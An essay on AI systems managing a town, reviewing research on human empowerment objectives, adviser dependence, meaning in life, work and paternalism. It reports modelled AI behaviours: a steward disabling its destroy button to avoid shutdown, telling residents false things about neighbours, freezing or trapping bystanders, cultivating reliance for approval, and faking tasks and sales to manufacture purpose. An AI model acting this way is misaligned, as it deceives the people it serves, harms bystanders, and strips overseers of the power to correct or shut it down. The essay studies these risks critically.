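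The user study is small, and its ordinary assistant was an untrained model whose suggestions were cut off at a fixed length. The empowering assistant made 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary one, and they were about half as long, so people may have preferred it just because it interrupted them less. Nobody tested whether the participants became better or worse at programming.

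A steward that followed this method would book a routine dental check-up but leave a choice of career to the resident. Predictable actions can still matter to people, though. A man who has phoned his brother every Sunday for thirty years is easy to predict, but he wouldn't want the steward to make the call for him. The steward can also make people predictable. If a woman has accepted every job the steward offered her for eight years, she will almost certainly accept the next, so the method would have the steward accept it for her. Mitelut and colleagues regard this kind of prediction as a warning sign, because an AI that can anticipate people's choices can also pre-empt them.

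*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far empowerment can diverge from the ability to get what one wants. Suppose one version of the steward lets a resident choose among four jobs, and another assigns her a job but lets her paint her front door any of 1,024 colours. The first gives her 2 bits of empowerment and the second gives her 10, so a steward maximising empowerment would offer the choice of paint. The paper proves that this gap can be arbitrarily large. But a person can't have a great ability to get what she wants and little empowerment, because reliably achieving many different goals requires influence over the outcome. In small simulated worlds, empowerment and goal attainment tended to rise together, but they agreed on which situation was best only about half the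 time.

### From one goal to a whole town

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures power by the goals people can reach. The AI it describes needs a list of goals people might have, a model of how the world works, and a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, but it doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants.

The calculation begins with a person's capability to reach a single goal. If goal $g$ already holds in situation $s$, her capability $C(s,g)$ is 1. If everything ends without her reaching it, her capability is 0. Otherwise,

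$$C(s,g)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C(s',g)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what might happen, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This makes $C$ the probability that she would reach the goal if she tried, with a discount for delay. A goal she is certain to reach in ten steps scores 0.90 when $\gamma=0.99$. The model allows for people's habits and mistakes, so the right to refuse a job through a form fourteen screens deep would count for little.

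Her individual power combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a set of axioms. One is that adding a goal she can't reach doesn't change her power. Another is that her power across two unrelated parts of life is the sum of her power in each. For example, someone who can choose among four jobs and, independently, among four flats has sixteen combinations. That is 4 bits of power, 2 from the jobs and 2 from the flats.

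The exponent $\zeta$ must be greater than 1, which makes a few reliable goals worth more than many doubtful ones. Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta=2$ because it makes the scale symmetrical. If she can choose any of four outcomes for certain, she has 2 bits. If a lottery picks one of the four whatever she does, she has −2. With $\zeta=2$, one certain goal and three at even odds give

$$\log_2\left(1+3\times0.5^2\right)=\log_2 1.75\approx0.81$$

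bits, far fewer than the 2 bits she would have if all four were certain.

Squaring also favors goals that people are already likely to reach. Raising a chance from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.11 to the sum, but raising one from 10 to 20 percent adds only 0.03. The steward therefore has more reason to make a young pianist's likely apprenticeship certain than to improve her small chance of a concert career, even if she would much rather have the career.

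Power across a population is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is person $h$'s power and $\xi$ determines how strongly the formula favours people with little of it. With $\xi=1$, two people with 2 bits each give

$$-\log_2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac14\right)=1$$

If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, the total is the same but the score is

$$-\log_2\left(\tfrac1{16}+1\right)\approx-0.09$$

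A steward that maximised $P$ would much rather share power equally than give it all to one resident.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, chose $\xi=1$ so that no gain to one other person could justify taking away somebody's last choice between two options. This protection is weak in a town. If three residents have 1 bit each, reducing one to 0 while raising the other two to 3 bits increases $P$ from −0.58 to −0.32. The 2026 paper proves that the last choice is protected against gains to $k$ others who start with 1 bit each if $k\leq2^{\xi}-1$. To protect one resident against gains to the other 19,999, the council would need a $\xi$ of about 14.3.

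The last step adds up power over time:

$$L=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{u\geq t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P_u}\right)^{\rho}\right]$$

Here $P_u$ is the population's power at time $u$, and $\gamma_r$ discounts the future. A higher $\eta$ makes the AI avoid bad periods more strongly, and a higher $\rho$ does the same for uncertain futures. If both are 1 and discounting is negligible, two years at $P=1$ give a long-term score of 0. A year at $P=3$ followed by a year at $P=-1$ has the same average power but scores about −1.09. The steward therefore has a reason not to give residents a lot of freedom now if they will lose most of it later.

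The AI then favours actions with higher $L$ without always choosing the highest. Heitzig and Potham limit the optimisation in this way because the world model may be wrong and the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

### What a power-preserving steward would do

Some of the behaviour Heitzig and Potham predict would be welcome. For example, an AI using their formula would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. Suppose a resident presses the wrong button one time in ten, and $\gamma=0.99$. If the steward obeys at once, the resident's capability to get the result she wants is 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.964. Asking twice gives 0.958, slightly less than asking once, because of the delay and the extra chances to make a mistake, so the steward should ask once.

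It would also limit the number of options it offers. Suppose a resident choosing a flat is 7.4 times as likely to pick the one she wants as any given alternative. Six flats would give her about 1.1 bits of power. Forty would give her only 0.02 bits, because she would usually end up with the wrong one. A steward maximising ordinary empowerment would offer her all forty. Heitzig and Potham also expect their AI to make binding promises about how it will respond to orders, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

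A less welcome prediction is that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. For example, residents might each be willing to join a flood defence scheme only if most of their neighbours did. The steward could get the scheme started by telling every household that the others had already signed up. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about others and what the AI itself expects. This would discourage the lie about the neighbours, but it might not cover the lie about the college, which misrepresents an institution's decision.

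The AI would also tend to resist permanent shutdown. Heitzig and Potham analyse a model in which it can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Destroying a useful AI would permanently deprive people of its help, so for most settings of the model the AI disables the destroy button. In one numerical example, where people have 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, the AI leaves the pause button enabled only if it expects them to press it less than about one time in eleven. A council that wanted to replace its AI steward might be unable to, because the steward had made itself so useful.

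Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. That is a weak reassurance if the formula or the world model is wrong, which is when people would most need the shutdown button.

All of this is theory and toy models. The formal results about behaviour concern one person and a few options, and no formal analysis supports the prediction about false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham hadn't yet tested the objective in a large environment or with real people, and they call for independent researchers to look for ways it fails.

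### Power for one person at another's expense

Most work on empowering assistants involves one AI helping one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander. A simulated user and a simulated bystander walk to goals that keep changing position on a five-by-five grid, while an assistant that serves only the user can move boxes to clear a path or block one. By the researchers' definition, the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's actions influence what happens less than they would with an assistant acting at random.

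The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained one version of each kind to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's current goal and help with it.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: empowerment training | Bystander disempowered: goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
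| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. Some blocked narrow passages. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed that corner. Assistants that could freeze the bystander often did so when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The assistant that used the empowerment calculation had less reason to stop the bystander, because the calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

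These percentages include any loss of influence, however small. The simulated bystanders also never adapted, while a real person would complain or find another route. But the assistants' objective did not include harming anyone, and the same thing could happen in an office. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work.

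An assistant can instead maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This version increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's formula would also favour whichever person had less power, but Yang and colleagues tested only the plain sum. A steward that counted all 20,000 residents would still treat people in the next town as bystanders unless the council included them.

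### Losing power by taking advice

One response to these concerns is to remove the steward's control over housing and jobs and let it only give advice, which residents could always ignore. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that this is less safe than it sounds. In the paper's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't work out the route on her own.

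In the model, $r_t$ is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. It changes according to

$$r_{t+1}=(1-d)\,r_t+b\,(1-r_t)$$

where $b$ is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance and $d$ is how fast reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the user's approval. Oberman assumes that people who already rely on the adviser question its answers less and rate them higher. In each round the adviser can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance.

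In the paper's worked example, reliance starts at zero and never fades. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points immediately and adds 0.01 points in every later round. Each round counts 95 percent as much as the one before. In a 15-round conversation, the first message can add back at most 0.097 points, so it isn't worth sending. A sixteenth round raises that to 0.102, which makes the message worth sending. One extra round therefore changes the adviser's best strategy, though neither the adviser's reward nor the user has changed. If the conversation never ends, the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice about 47 percent of the time.

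Oberman measures a person's power by what that person can guarantee whatever the adviser says. In the example, the person values a hard task and would always do it if left alone, but the adviser steers her towards an easier one. At 47 percent reliance, she can guarantee doing the hard task only 53 percent of the time. A kind adviser might never exploit her reliance, and Oberman's accounting credits it for its help, but she still can't guarantee that she will always do the hard task.

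A safety check before launch wouldn't detect this problem, because reliance starts at zero and no single message does much harm. Oberman shows that a fixed limit on $r_t$ would bound how much of the guarantee a person could lose. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove its incentive to build reliance, as in the 15-round sessions. Both measures would also sacrifice some useful help, and neither would undo what had already happened, such as a resident selling her shop on the steward's advice.

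The change at exactly 16 rounds depends on numbers that Oberman chose and nobody has measured in real users. The model also leaves out the best use of advice. A driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a better route of her own, but in the model she either obeys or does what she would have done anyway. This makes advice look worse than it is for people who think about it. But the model also omits changes in what people want and the loss of unused skills, both of which could make dependence worse.

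### Which goals are worth reaching?

Heitzig and Potham's formula ignores front-door colours only if someone leaves them off the list of goals. They acknowledge that the way the list divides goals can distort the result. Suppose it has one entry for opening a shop and fifty for holiday destinations. If a steward ends loans to new shops but makes one more destination reachable, the resident's power, as the formula measures it, stays the same. They suggest making every state of the world a goal, so that designers don't have to write a list. But someone still has to decide how detailed the model of the world should be, and a model with 1,024 door colours would have a separate state, and therefore a separate goal, for each colour.

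The refusal to judge goals is deliberate and has a good case behind it. A council that isn't sure what makes a life go well may not want its steward to decide that a shop matters more than a holiday. The exact list also matters less when losses are large. If the steward locks a man's door every evening, the man loses the pub, the river, evening classes and visits to friends, so his score would fall on almost any reasonable list. The choice of list matters much more when the steward has to weigh one kind of freedom against another.

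The goals could instead have weights. Sen would leave the weights to public discussion. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could learn which goals people are likely to have and give those more weight. This would make the steward more useful to a resident with settled aims, but it would bring back the problem that Mitelut and colleagues described. If the steward discourages people from opening shops, fewer of them will want to. The steward would then give that goal less weight, so its objective would include a smaller penalty for closing off the goal altogether.

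### Whose power is it?

Heitzig and Potham's formula measures what people can achieve while the AI is there to help. Suppose one AI steward handles everything for a resident, so she can reach any of sixteen goals with its help but has only one possible outcome without it. Another spends time teaching her, so she can reach eight goals with its help and four on her own. If she is certain to reach whichever goal she chooses, the first steward gives her 4 bits and the second gives her 3, so the formula ranks the first higher even though it leaves her helpless without it.

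They propose making the AI assume that it might break down. With $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all set to 1, the better steward at any moment is the one with the lower average of $2^{-I}$. If the chance that the steward is out of service is $q$, the two averages are

$$\frac{1-q}{16}+q\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-q}{8}+\frac{q}{4}$$

The teaching steward does better only if $q$ is greater than 1 in 13. A reliable steward would break down far less often than that, so the council would have to make it plan for more failures than expected, or choose parameters that put more weight on the worst outcomes.

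People depend on GPS and doctors without becoming less powerful. But a resident can usually find another doctor, and no doctor also controls her flat and her job. A resident who can do nothing without her steward has almost no power of her own by Oberman's standard, even if it always helps her, because the steward could stop helping. That standard, if applied strictly, would also count ordinary reliance on doctors as a loss of power, so it probably works better as a second measure alongside what she can do with help.

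The council could take that second measurement by switching the steward off in a few streets for a day and seeing what residents still managed to do. A steward built on Heitzig and Potham's formula would probably allow this if it happened rarely, but might disable the switch if the council wanted to do it often.

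## Can an AI give people meaning and purpose?

A steward that protected residents' power to act could still leave them with nothing they thought worth doing. The council might then add meaning to the steward's target, but it would have to define the term. People can feel that their lives are meaningful and be wrong, and a steward that controls their jobs and much of their news could probably produce that feeling without making their lives meaningful.

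### Loving something worth loving

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2010) argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. A person must love something worth loving and be actively engaged with it.

Wolf explained these conditions in an earlier essay by describing three characters who each lack one thing. A philosophy handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) summarises them.

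| Wolf's character | What is missing | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| The Blob | Active engagement | A resident watches television while the steward runs her life |
| The Useless | A project of positive value | A resident spends his days checking timetables that nobody will use |
| The Bankrupt | Some degree of success | A resident trains for years for a trade that the steward then automates |

Activity alone isn't enough. The handout mentions a housewife whose days are full but who is only going through the motions.

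The requirement of objective worth is the most disputed part of the account. *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life* (2016), a critical commentary, explains that Wolf needs it because some lives don't strike us as meaningful even though the people living them have found something they love, such as looking after a goldfish. The philosopher Todd May, quoted in The Dish's *The Worthy Life* (2011), similarly says that a life of tiddlywinks isn't meaningful, however gripping the player finds it. A person who loves keeping goldfish might reasonably ask why stamps or opera are any more worthwhile.

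Richard Taylor, an American philosopher, gave the best-known rival account in 1970. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor imagined that the gods also inject him with something that makes him want to roll stones. Taylor thought Sisyphus's life would then have all the meaning a life can have, because meaning comes from a person's own will to do what he is doing. On this account, nobody has to decide whether some activities are more worthwhile than others.

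On Taylor's view, the steward could give a resident meaning by making him want whatever he already does all day. On Wolf's view, the activity must also be worthwhile, so Sisyphus's life would be no more meaningful after an injection that made him want to roll his stone. Taylor's view more readily allows that people can find meaning in odd hobbies, but it is a very dangerous objective for a system that can change what people want.

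### What the questionnaires measure

Psychologists mostly study the feeling that one's life is meaningful. Catapano, Quoidbach and colleagues (2022) define meaning as the experience of one's life as having value (it seems important), purpose (it has a direction) and coherence (it makes sense).

A widely used measure is the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which Michael Steger and colleagues published in 2006. It has ten statements, each rated from 1 (absolutely untrue) to 7 (absolutely true). Five measure whether people feel their lives have meaning, and five measure whether they are searching for it. The score for the presence of meaning is

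$$P=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+(8-x_5)$$

where the first four statements are positive, such as "I understand my life's meaning", and the fifth is "My life has no clear purpose". A resident who gives 6 to each of the first four and 2 to the last scores 30 out of 35. The devoted goldfish keeper could easily score 35.

Carol Ryff's 1989 scales cover purpose in life alongside autonomy, personal growth, mastery of one's surroundings, good relationships and self-acceptance. A council that used them would at least ask residents whether they felt able to run their own lives, though the answers would still be self-reports.

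Sameer, Eid and Veenhoven (2023), in *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, point out that the more aspects of meaning a questionnaire covers, the harder it is to tell what it measures. One older test includes a question about suicidal thoughts, so part of its link with happiness comes from that question. They also note that a person can see little meaning in her life and be quite satisfied with that.

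### Three needs

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, offers an explanation for such feelings. It holds that everyone, whatever their culture, needs autonomy, competence and relatedness. Competence is feeling effective at things one cares about, and relatedness is caring for others and being cared for in return. Autonomy here means acting willingly and in line with one's own values. It doesn't mean doing everything alone, so a resident who gladly asks the steward to do her taxes loses none of it.

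In 2015, Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,051 students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, students whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were better satisfied reported greater well-being, whether or not they placed much importance on those needs. Martela, Ryan and Steger later found that satisfaction of each need also predicted a sense of meaning, as did the feeling of doing good for others. These studies rely on self-reports, so a cheerful mood could raise people's ratings of both their need satisfaction and their well-being or sense of meaning.

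Experiments on rewards give firmer evidence about one part of the theory. Deci, Koestner and Ryan reviewed 128 of them in 1999 and found that people who expected a payment or prize for an interesting task were less likely to continue it by choice afterwards. Praise tended to have the opposite effect, at least among adults. Other psychologists dispute how often rewards do this harm outside the laboratory, but a steward that awarded points for gardening could make people less likely to garden by choice.

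Sameer and colleagues doubt that people have a further innate need for meaning itself. They argue that if people had such a need, meaning and satisfaction should go together everywhere.

### Poor countries, meaningful lives

In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener compared 132 countries using the Gallup World Poll. They found that people in rich countries rated their lives more highly, but people in poor countries were more likely to find theirs meaningful. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, the poll asked more than 140,000 people in 2007, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?"

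Among individual Americans, though, the more satisfied also report more meaning. Sameer and colleagues reviewed 171 findings and found a positive link between individuals and a negative one between countries. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose two people in a rich country score 7 and 8 for satisfaction, and 5 and 6 for meaning. Two people in a poor country score 4 and 5 for satisfaction, and 7 and 8 for meaning. In each country the more satisfied person finds more meaning, but the rich country has more satisfaction and less meaning overall. This pattern also weakens the case against an innate need for meaning, because rich countries may simply meet people's other needs better.

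The divergence depends partly on how researchers ask about satisfaction. Oishi and Diener used a question that asks people to place their lives on a ladder from the worst to the best possible life. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* compares questions across 22 countries and finds a correlation of 0.58 between ladder scores and national income per person, but only 0.05 for a plain life satisfaction question like the one the council uses. With so few countries, the second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.38 to 0.46. The ladder may lead people to think about money, so the gap between meaning and plain satisfaction could be smaller than Oishi and Diener's result suggests.

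The finding that meaning declines with wealth looks more reliable, because *The Global Flourishing Study* also found this, but it doesn't claim that wealth causes the decline.

Oishi and Diener found that religion accounted for part of the difference, even after they allowed for education, birth rates and individualism. A steward scored on meaning might therefore try to make people more religious. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, people who attend services more than once a week average 7.67 out of 10 for flourishing, compared with 6.86 for those who never go. But people usually hold a faith because they think it is true. If a man found out that the steward had converted him because believers score higher, he would have good reason to feel cheated.

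### Plants and visitors

The steward could instead give people more to decide and look after. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin describe the most famous test of this, at a Connecticut nursing home, in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that residents were frail partly because the home left them almost nothing to decide.

In a talk to residents on one floor, the home's administrator stressed their responsibility for themselves, and they got choices to make and a plant to care for. On another floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, and the staff watered their plants. The first group became more alert and active and reported a greater sense of well-being than the second.

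Eighteen months later, Rodin and Langer reported that the benefits had lasted and that fewer people in the first group had died. The psychologist Green (2014) gives the numbers.

| Group | Died | Survived | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| More responsibility | 7 | 40 | 15% |
| Staff responsible | 13 | 31 | 30% |

The original paper gave this difference a z-score of 3.14, which would make it very unlikely to be due to chance. A correction a year later lowered the score to about 1.7. If responsibility had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about 8 times in 100, more often than the 5 in 100 that psychologists usually allow. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, quotes the correction's advice that the deaths need "a more cautious interpretation". Hall also notes that researchers have cited the original more than 900 times and the correction perhaps three times.

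Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality. Halving the death rate would be an enormous benefit, but with a difference of only six deaths, the study was too small to confirm it or rule it out.

A larger problem is that Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors, not individual residents, to the two treatments. They chose two floors whose residents seemed similar and picked at random which floor got which treatment. If one floor had kinder nurses or more sunlight, its residents had an even chance of getting the plants. The short-term results also cover only some of the residents. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, lists 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 percent.

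Later reforms are consistent with this. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes a nursing home that let residents decide when to get up and have breakfast. It also describes a change to more homelike buildings and routines, after which adverse health events fell. Reforms like these change many things at once, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from choice.

In another 1976 experiment, which had a more worrying sequel, Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home for two months. Ten residents chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Ten had no say but knew when to expect their visitor, ten had visitors who dropped in unannounced, and ten had no visits. Residents who could control or predict the visits did better than the others.

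Schulz and Barbara Hanusa then followed the same people for three and a half years after the visits stopped. The two groups that had gained declined sharply, while the other two stayed fairly stable. The decline can't easily be explained by residents missing the students, because those with unannounced visitors had lost them too. Each group had ten people, so a few illnesses could have caused much of the difference, but the result should still trouble anyone planning to give people purpose through a service that might be withdrawn.

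Langer and Rodin's residents seemed to keep their gains. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that this was because the nursing home had encouraged its residents to think of themselves as capable, whereas the residents in their own study got their control from an outside programme. If they were right, a steward that organises all of a resident's hobbies could leave her worse off when its contract ends than if it had never started. Helping her set up a gardening club that she and her neighbours can run would be much safer.

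### People who don't have to work

Many people find purpose in paid work, and the steward has taken over much of that work, or at least the task of finding it. Chan and colleagues cite an American poll in which 67 percent of people said that everyone needs a job to have purpose and dignity, but their review gives a more complicated picture.

Losing a job can do serious harm, and lost income explains only part of it. After factory closures in Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, workers who lost their jobs were 79 percent more likely to die within the year and still 11 percent more likely to die twenty years later. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that, besides an income, a job gives people a structure for their day, contact with others, status, regular activity and a share in a common purpose. An Australian study of unemployed people found that financial strain was the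 best predictor of their well-being, but that status, structure and common purpose also mattered. Social contact didn't, perhaps because people without jobs still see their friends.

In Swedish and American studies, 85 to 89 percent of lottery winners kept working even though they could afford to stop. Average prizes ranged from nearly $400,000 to $7.2 million. Many winners used the money to work shorter hours or take a few weeks off. These findings don't show that everyone loves work, because winners are more likely to keep working if they find their jobs rewarding and think of them as part of who they are. Winners also live among people who still have jobs.

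Retirement shows that people can do well without a job. More than 90 percent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, wellbeing changed little for about 70 percent, fell and then recovered for 25 percent, and rose for 5 percent. On average, retirees' sense of purpose falls slightly, although it often rises among people who leave hard jobs with little control. Early retirement also seems to cause some loss of memory and other mental abilities.

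The gap between willing and forced retirees suggests that choice explains much of the contrast with unemployment. In one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job adjusted worst, below even those who worked only because they needed the money and would rather have been at home. So a steward that finds everyone a job could harm some residents as much as one that abolishes all jobs.

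Status matters as well. Unemployed Germans become more satisfied when they reach the age at which they count as retired, even though their income and daily routine hardly change. Unemployment also hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are out of work. The results of *The Global Flourishing Study* are consistent with this. People looking for work average 6.51 for flourishing, compared with 7.20 for employees and 7.32 for the retired, and the gap between employees and the unemployed ranges from 1.50 points in the United States to 0.09 in Kenya. These figures compare different people at one point in time, so they can't show what would happen to someone who moved from one group to another.

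If nobody in the town has looked for work in years, residents may well have stopped feeling ashamed of not working. That would be a relief, but it would also make the council's satisfaction score a poor guide to whether they had found anything else to do.

A free choice at the start doesn't protect people forever. Chan and colleagues describe spouses who give up work and depend on a partner's income. Having their own money makes women more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones. When couples divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 percent on average and men's by 21 percent. A resident who happily stopped working in the steward's first year could be in a similar position if she wanted to leave its care in the eighth year.

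Volunteering replaces some of what a job provides. Older people seem to benefit from as little as an hour a week, and gain little more after two. The benefits are larger when volunteers feel appreciated, and Chan and colleagues' other evidence suggests that they would be smaller if the steward made every pensioner volunteer for two hours a week.

### Purpose made to order

Suppose a 58-year-old man loses his job planning bus routes because the steward does it better. When his meaning score falls, the steward asks him to check each day's timetable for errors. It has already checked every timetable, and it adds mistakes for him to find. He checks carefully, and about once a week he finds a mistake and feels useful.

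His score for meaning might rise from 15 to 30. All three needs in self-determination theory would also seem to be met, since he works willingly, does the job well and believes that passengers rely on him. Taylor would have to call his life meaningful if he loves the work. On Wolf's account, he still belongs to the category she calls the Useless, even though he thinks better of himself.

Taylor's view has trouble explaining how the man would react to the truth. He would probably say that his work had been a sham all along, not that it had been meaningful until he learned about the planted errors. He wanted to help people catch their buses, and feeling useful mattered to him as a sign that he was doing so. His situation is a small-scale version of the experience machine, although his desk and the timetables are real.

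The steward could also leave a task real but secretly guarantee its success. A woman opens a bakery and works fourteen hours a day. Few people like her bread, so the steward places large orders on behalf of the clinics, throws most of the loaves away, and lets her believe she has built a business.

The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement has a difficult process and a product, and that the process must competently cause the product. "Difficult" means that it takes a good deal of effort, and "competently" requires the person to understand what she is doing. The baker's work is difficult enough, but it doesn't cause the shop to survive, so on Bradford's account the shop's survival isn't her achievement. If she had burned every loaf, the orders would still have come. In terms of the empowerment measure, her baking carries no information about whether she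 stays in business.

Difficulty matters because it separates achieving something from just getting it. Most people don't feel proud of tying their shoelaces, but a woman who relearns how to do it after a stroke has done something impressive because of the effort it took. If the steward tied them for her, she would have the same result without having achieved it.

People can have help and still achieve something themselves. Scientists rely on instruments they couldn't build, and a rope can save a climber's life if she falls but doesn't get her up the rock. The steward could teach the baker bookkeeping, or tell her that people find her bread too salty, and the success would still be largely hers. This kind of help would also be better for her than the secret orders if she later borrowed money to open a second shop.

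Parents let small children win at board games, and few people think it wrong. They usually stop as the child gets older, partly because winning soon becomes worthless to a child who suspects the parent is losing on purpose. A defender of the steward could say that a frail man of 90 deserves the same kindness. That may be true for one evening of cards, but the bus planner has organised his life around the timetables.

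The steward also shouldn't make life harder just to create achievements. A surgeon who operated with a blunt knife would achieve more if the patient survived, but no patient would want the added risk. When other people depend on the result, it matters more than the satisfaction of whoever produces it.

### When nobody needs the work

This creates a problem if machines become better than people at everything useful. John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, calls part of this problem an "achievement gap". As machines take over, people contribute less to the results that matter, so they have fewer chances to achieve something by producing those results. A medical researcher who insists on finding a cure herself would delay it if a machine could find it sooner.

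In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher nevertheless argues that people could live well by playing games, in a very broad sense. He draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Carrying a golf ball to the hole would be easier than hitting it there, but golfers accept rules that forbid this because the rules make golf possible, so a machine that could put every ball in the hole would be no use to them.

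Games therefore avoid the medical researcher's problem. A chess player who finds a brilliant sacrifice has done something difficult through her own skill, so her achievement can meet Bradford's conditions even though a phone could have found the move. Computers have beaten the world's best players since the 1990s, and millions of people still play.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world in which technology could do everything, including things people now do in their spare time. Shopping, exercise and even parts of parenthood might become unnecessary. Bostrom argues that pleasure and rich experience would remain, along with activities people value for their own sake. People could also set themselves goals that limit how they may be reached, such as climbing a mountain without mechanical help. Other purposes come from relationships and traditions. A daughter who wants her father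 at her wedding won't accept a substitute, even a better-informed one, and a family that honours its dead by tending their graves may feel that having a machine do it wouldn't honour them.

The obvious objection is May's tiddlywinks player, whose lifetime of games may be difficult and absorbing without being about anything important. Danaher accepts that something would be lost if people no longer helped to discover important truths or relieve suffering, but thinks skill, friendship and shared play could still make for a very good life. Wolf's account also leaves some room for this, since many people would call good choral singing worthy of love even though it helps nobody survive.

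Retirement is perhaps the closest we have to a test, and retirees' experience mostly supports Danaher and Bostrom. Retirees do well with hobbies, grandchildren and an hour or two of volunteering, as long as they chose to stop work. But they have a career behind them, and other people think they have earned their rest, neither of which is true of a 25-year-old who has never had a job. Some lottery winners keep working, which also suggests that leisure isn't enough for everyone, at least while jobs are available.

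People who spent their lives playing games would still need protection from an AI steward with a target to hit. The AI could make every chess player win 60 percent of the time by telling some opponents to lose, but winning would then no longer be an achievement.

The bus planner and the timetable checker's desk raise a different possibility, because people in the town still need each other. Neighbours still quarrel, someone has to sit with the dying, and nobody is standing for the council. The steward could also leave some jobs undone on purpose. Suppose it stops clearing the path by the river and tells everyone it could do the work but is leaving it to volunteers. The obstacle is unnecessary in Suits's sense, but the consequences are real. If nobody turns up, brambles will close the path and the man of 75 will have to walk somewhere else.

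## Who decides what a good life is, and may the AI overrule people?

If the steward leaves the river path to volunteers, it has to accept that they may let the path close. Similarly, letting people run their own lives means accepting that some will do it badly. Suppose the steward handles payments for a delivery driver in the town who bets online most nights and has lost £9,000 this year. If it carries out every request without question, it will help him lose his house. If it blocks his bets because gambling lowers life satisfaction, it starts to govern him, and the same reasoning would justify restricting beer, motorbikes and unwise marriages.

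### Asking to be stopped

One Sunday afternoon, the driver tells the steward to refuse any bet after ten at night, even if he argues. At midnight on Tuesday he tries to bet, and argues when the steward refuses. The steward has to go against one of his wishes, and it should follow the Sunday one because he formed it calmly and with nights like Tuesday in mind. The steward also blocks the midnight bets of a woman next door, but unlike the driver, she never authorised it to.

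*Positive Alignment* calls the driver's case "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their own higher-order goals. It calls the woman's case "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. The paper compares good guidance to seeing a doctor or hiring a lawyer, where the client benefits from the expert's knowledge but still makes the final choice.

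The distinction is less clear when the aim is vague. If the driver asks for help with "living healthily", the steward could take this as permission to cut out his beer, his late nights and the friends he drinks with. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) suggests that an AI should first find out what the person cares about. The driver may want the energy to play football with his daughter and not care about his cholesterol, in which case he hasn't authorised anyone to manage it.

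Some people have no settled aim. In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, Perry (2023) imagines a diary chatbot for a man called Jimmy, who comes home miserable after a woman didn't laugh at his jokes. The chatbot asks him to describe the feeling, recall five or six other times he had it, and look for what those times had in common, but it gives no advice. Jimmy gradually comes to see "I'm not worth people's time" as a habit of thought rather than a fact. Perry, a psychology researcher and coach, objects to trying to make AI benevolent at all, because doing so hands the machine moral decisions that people could make themselves.

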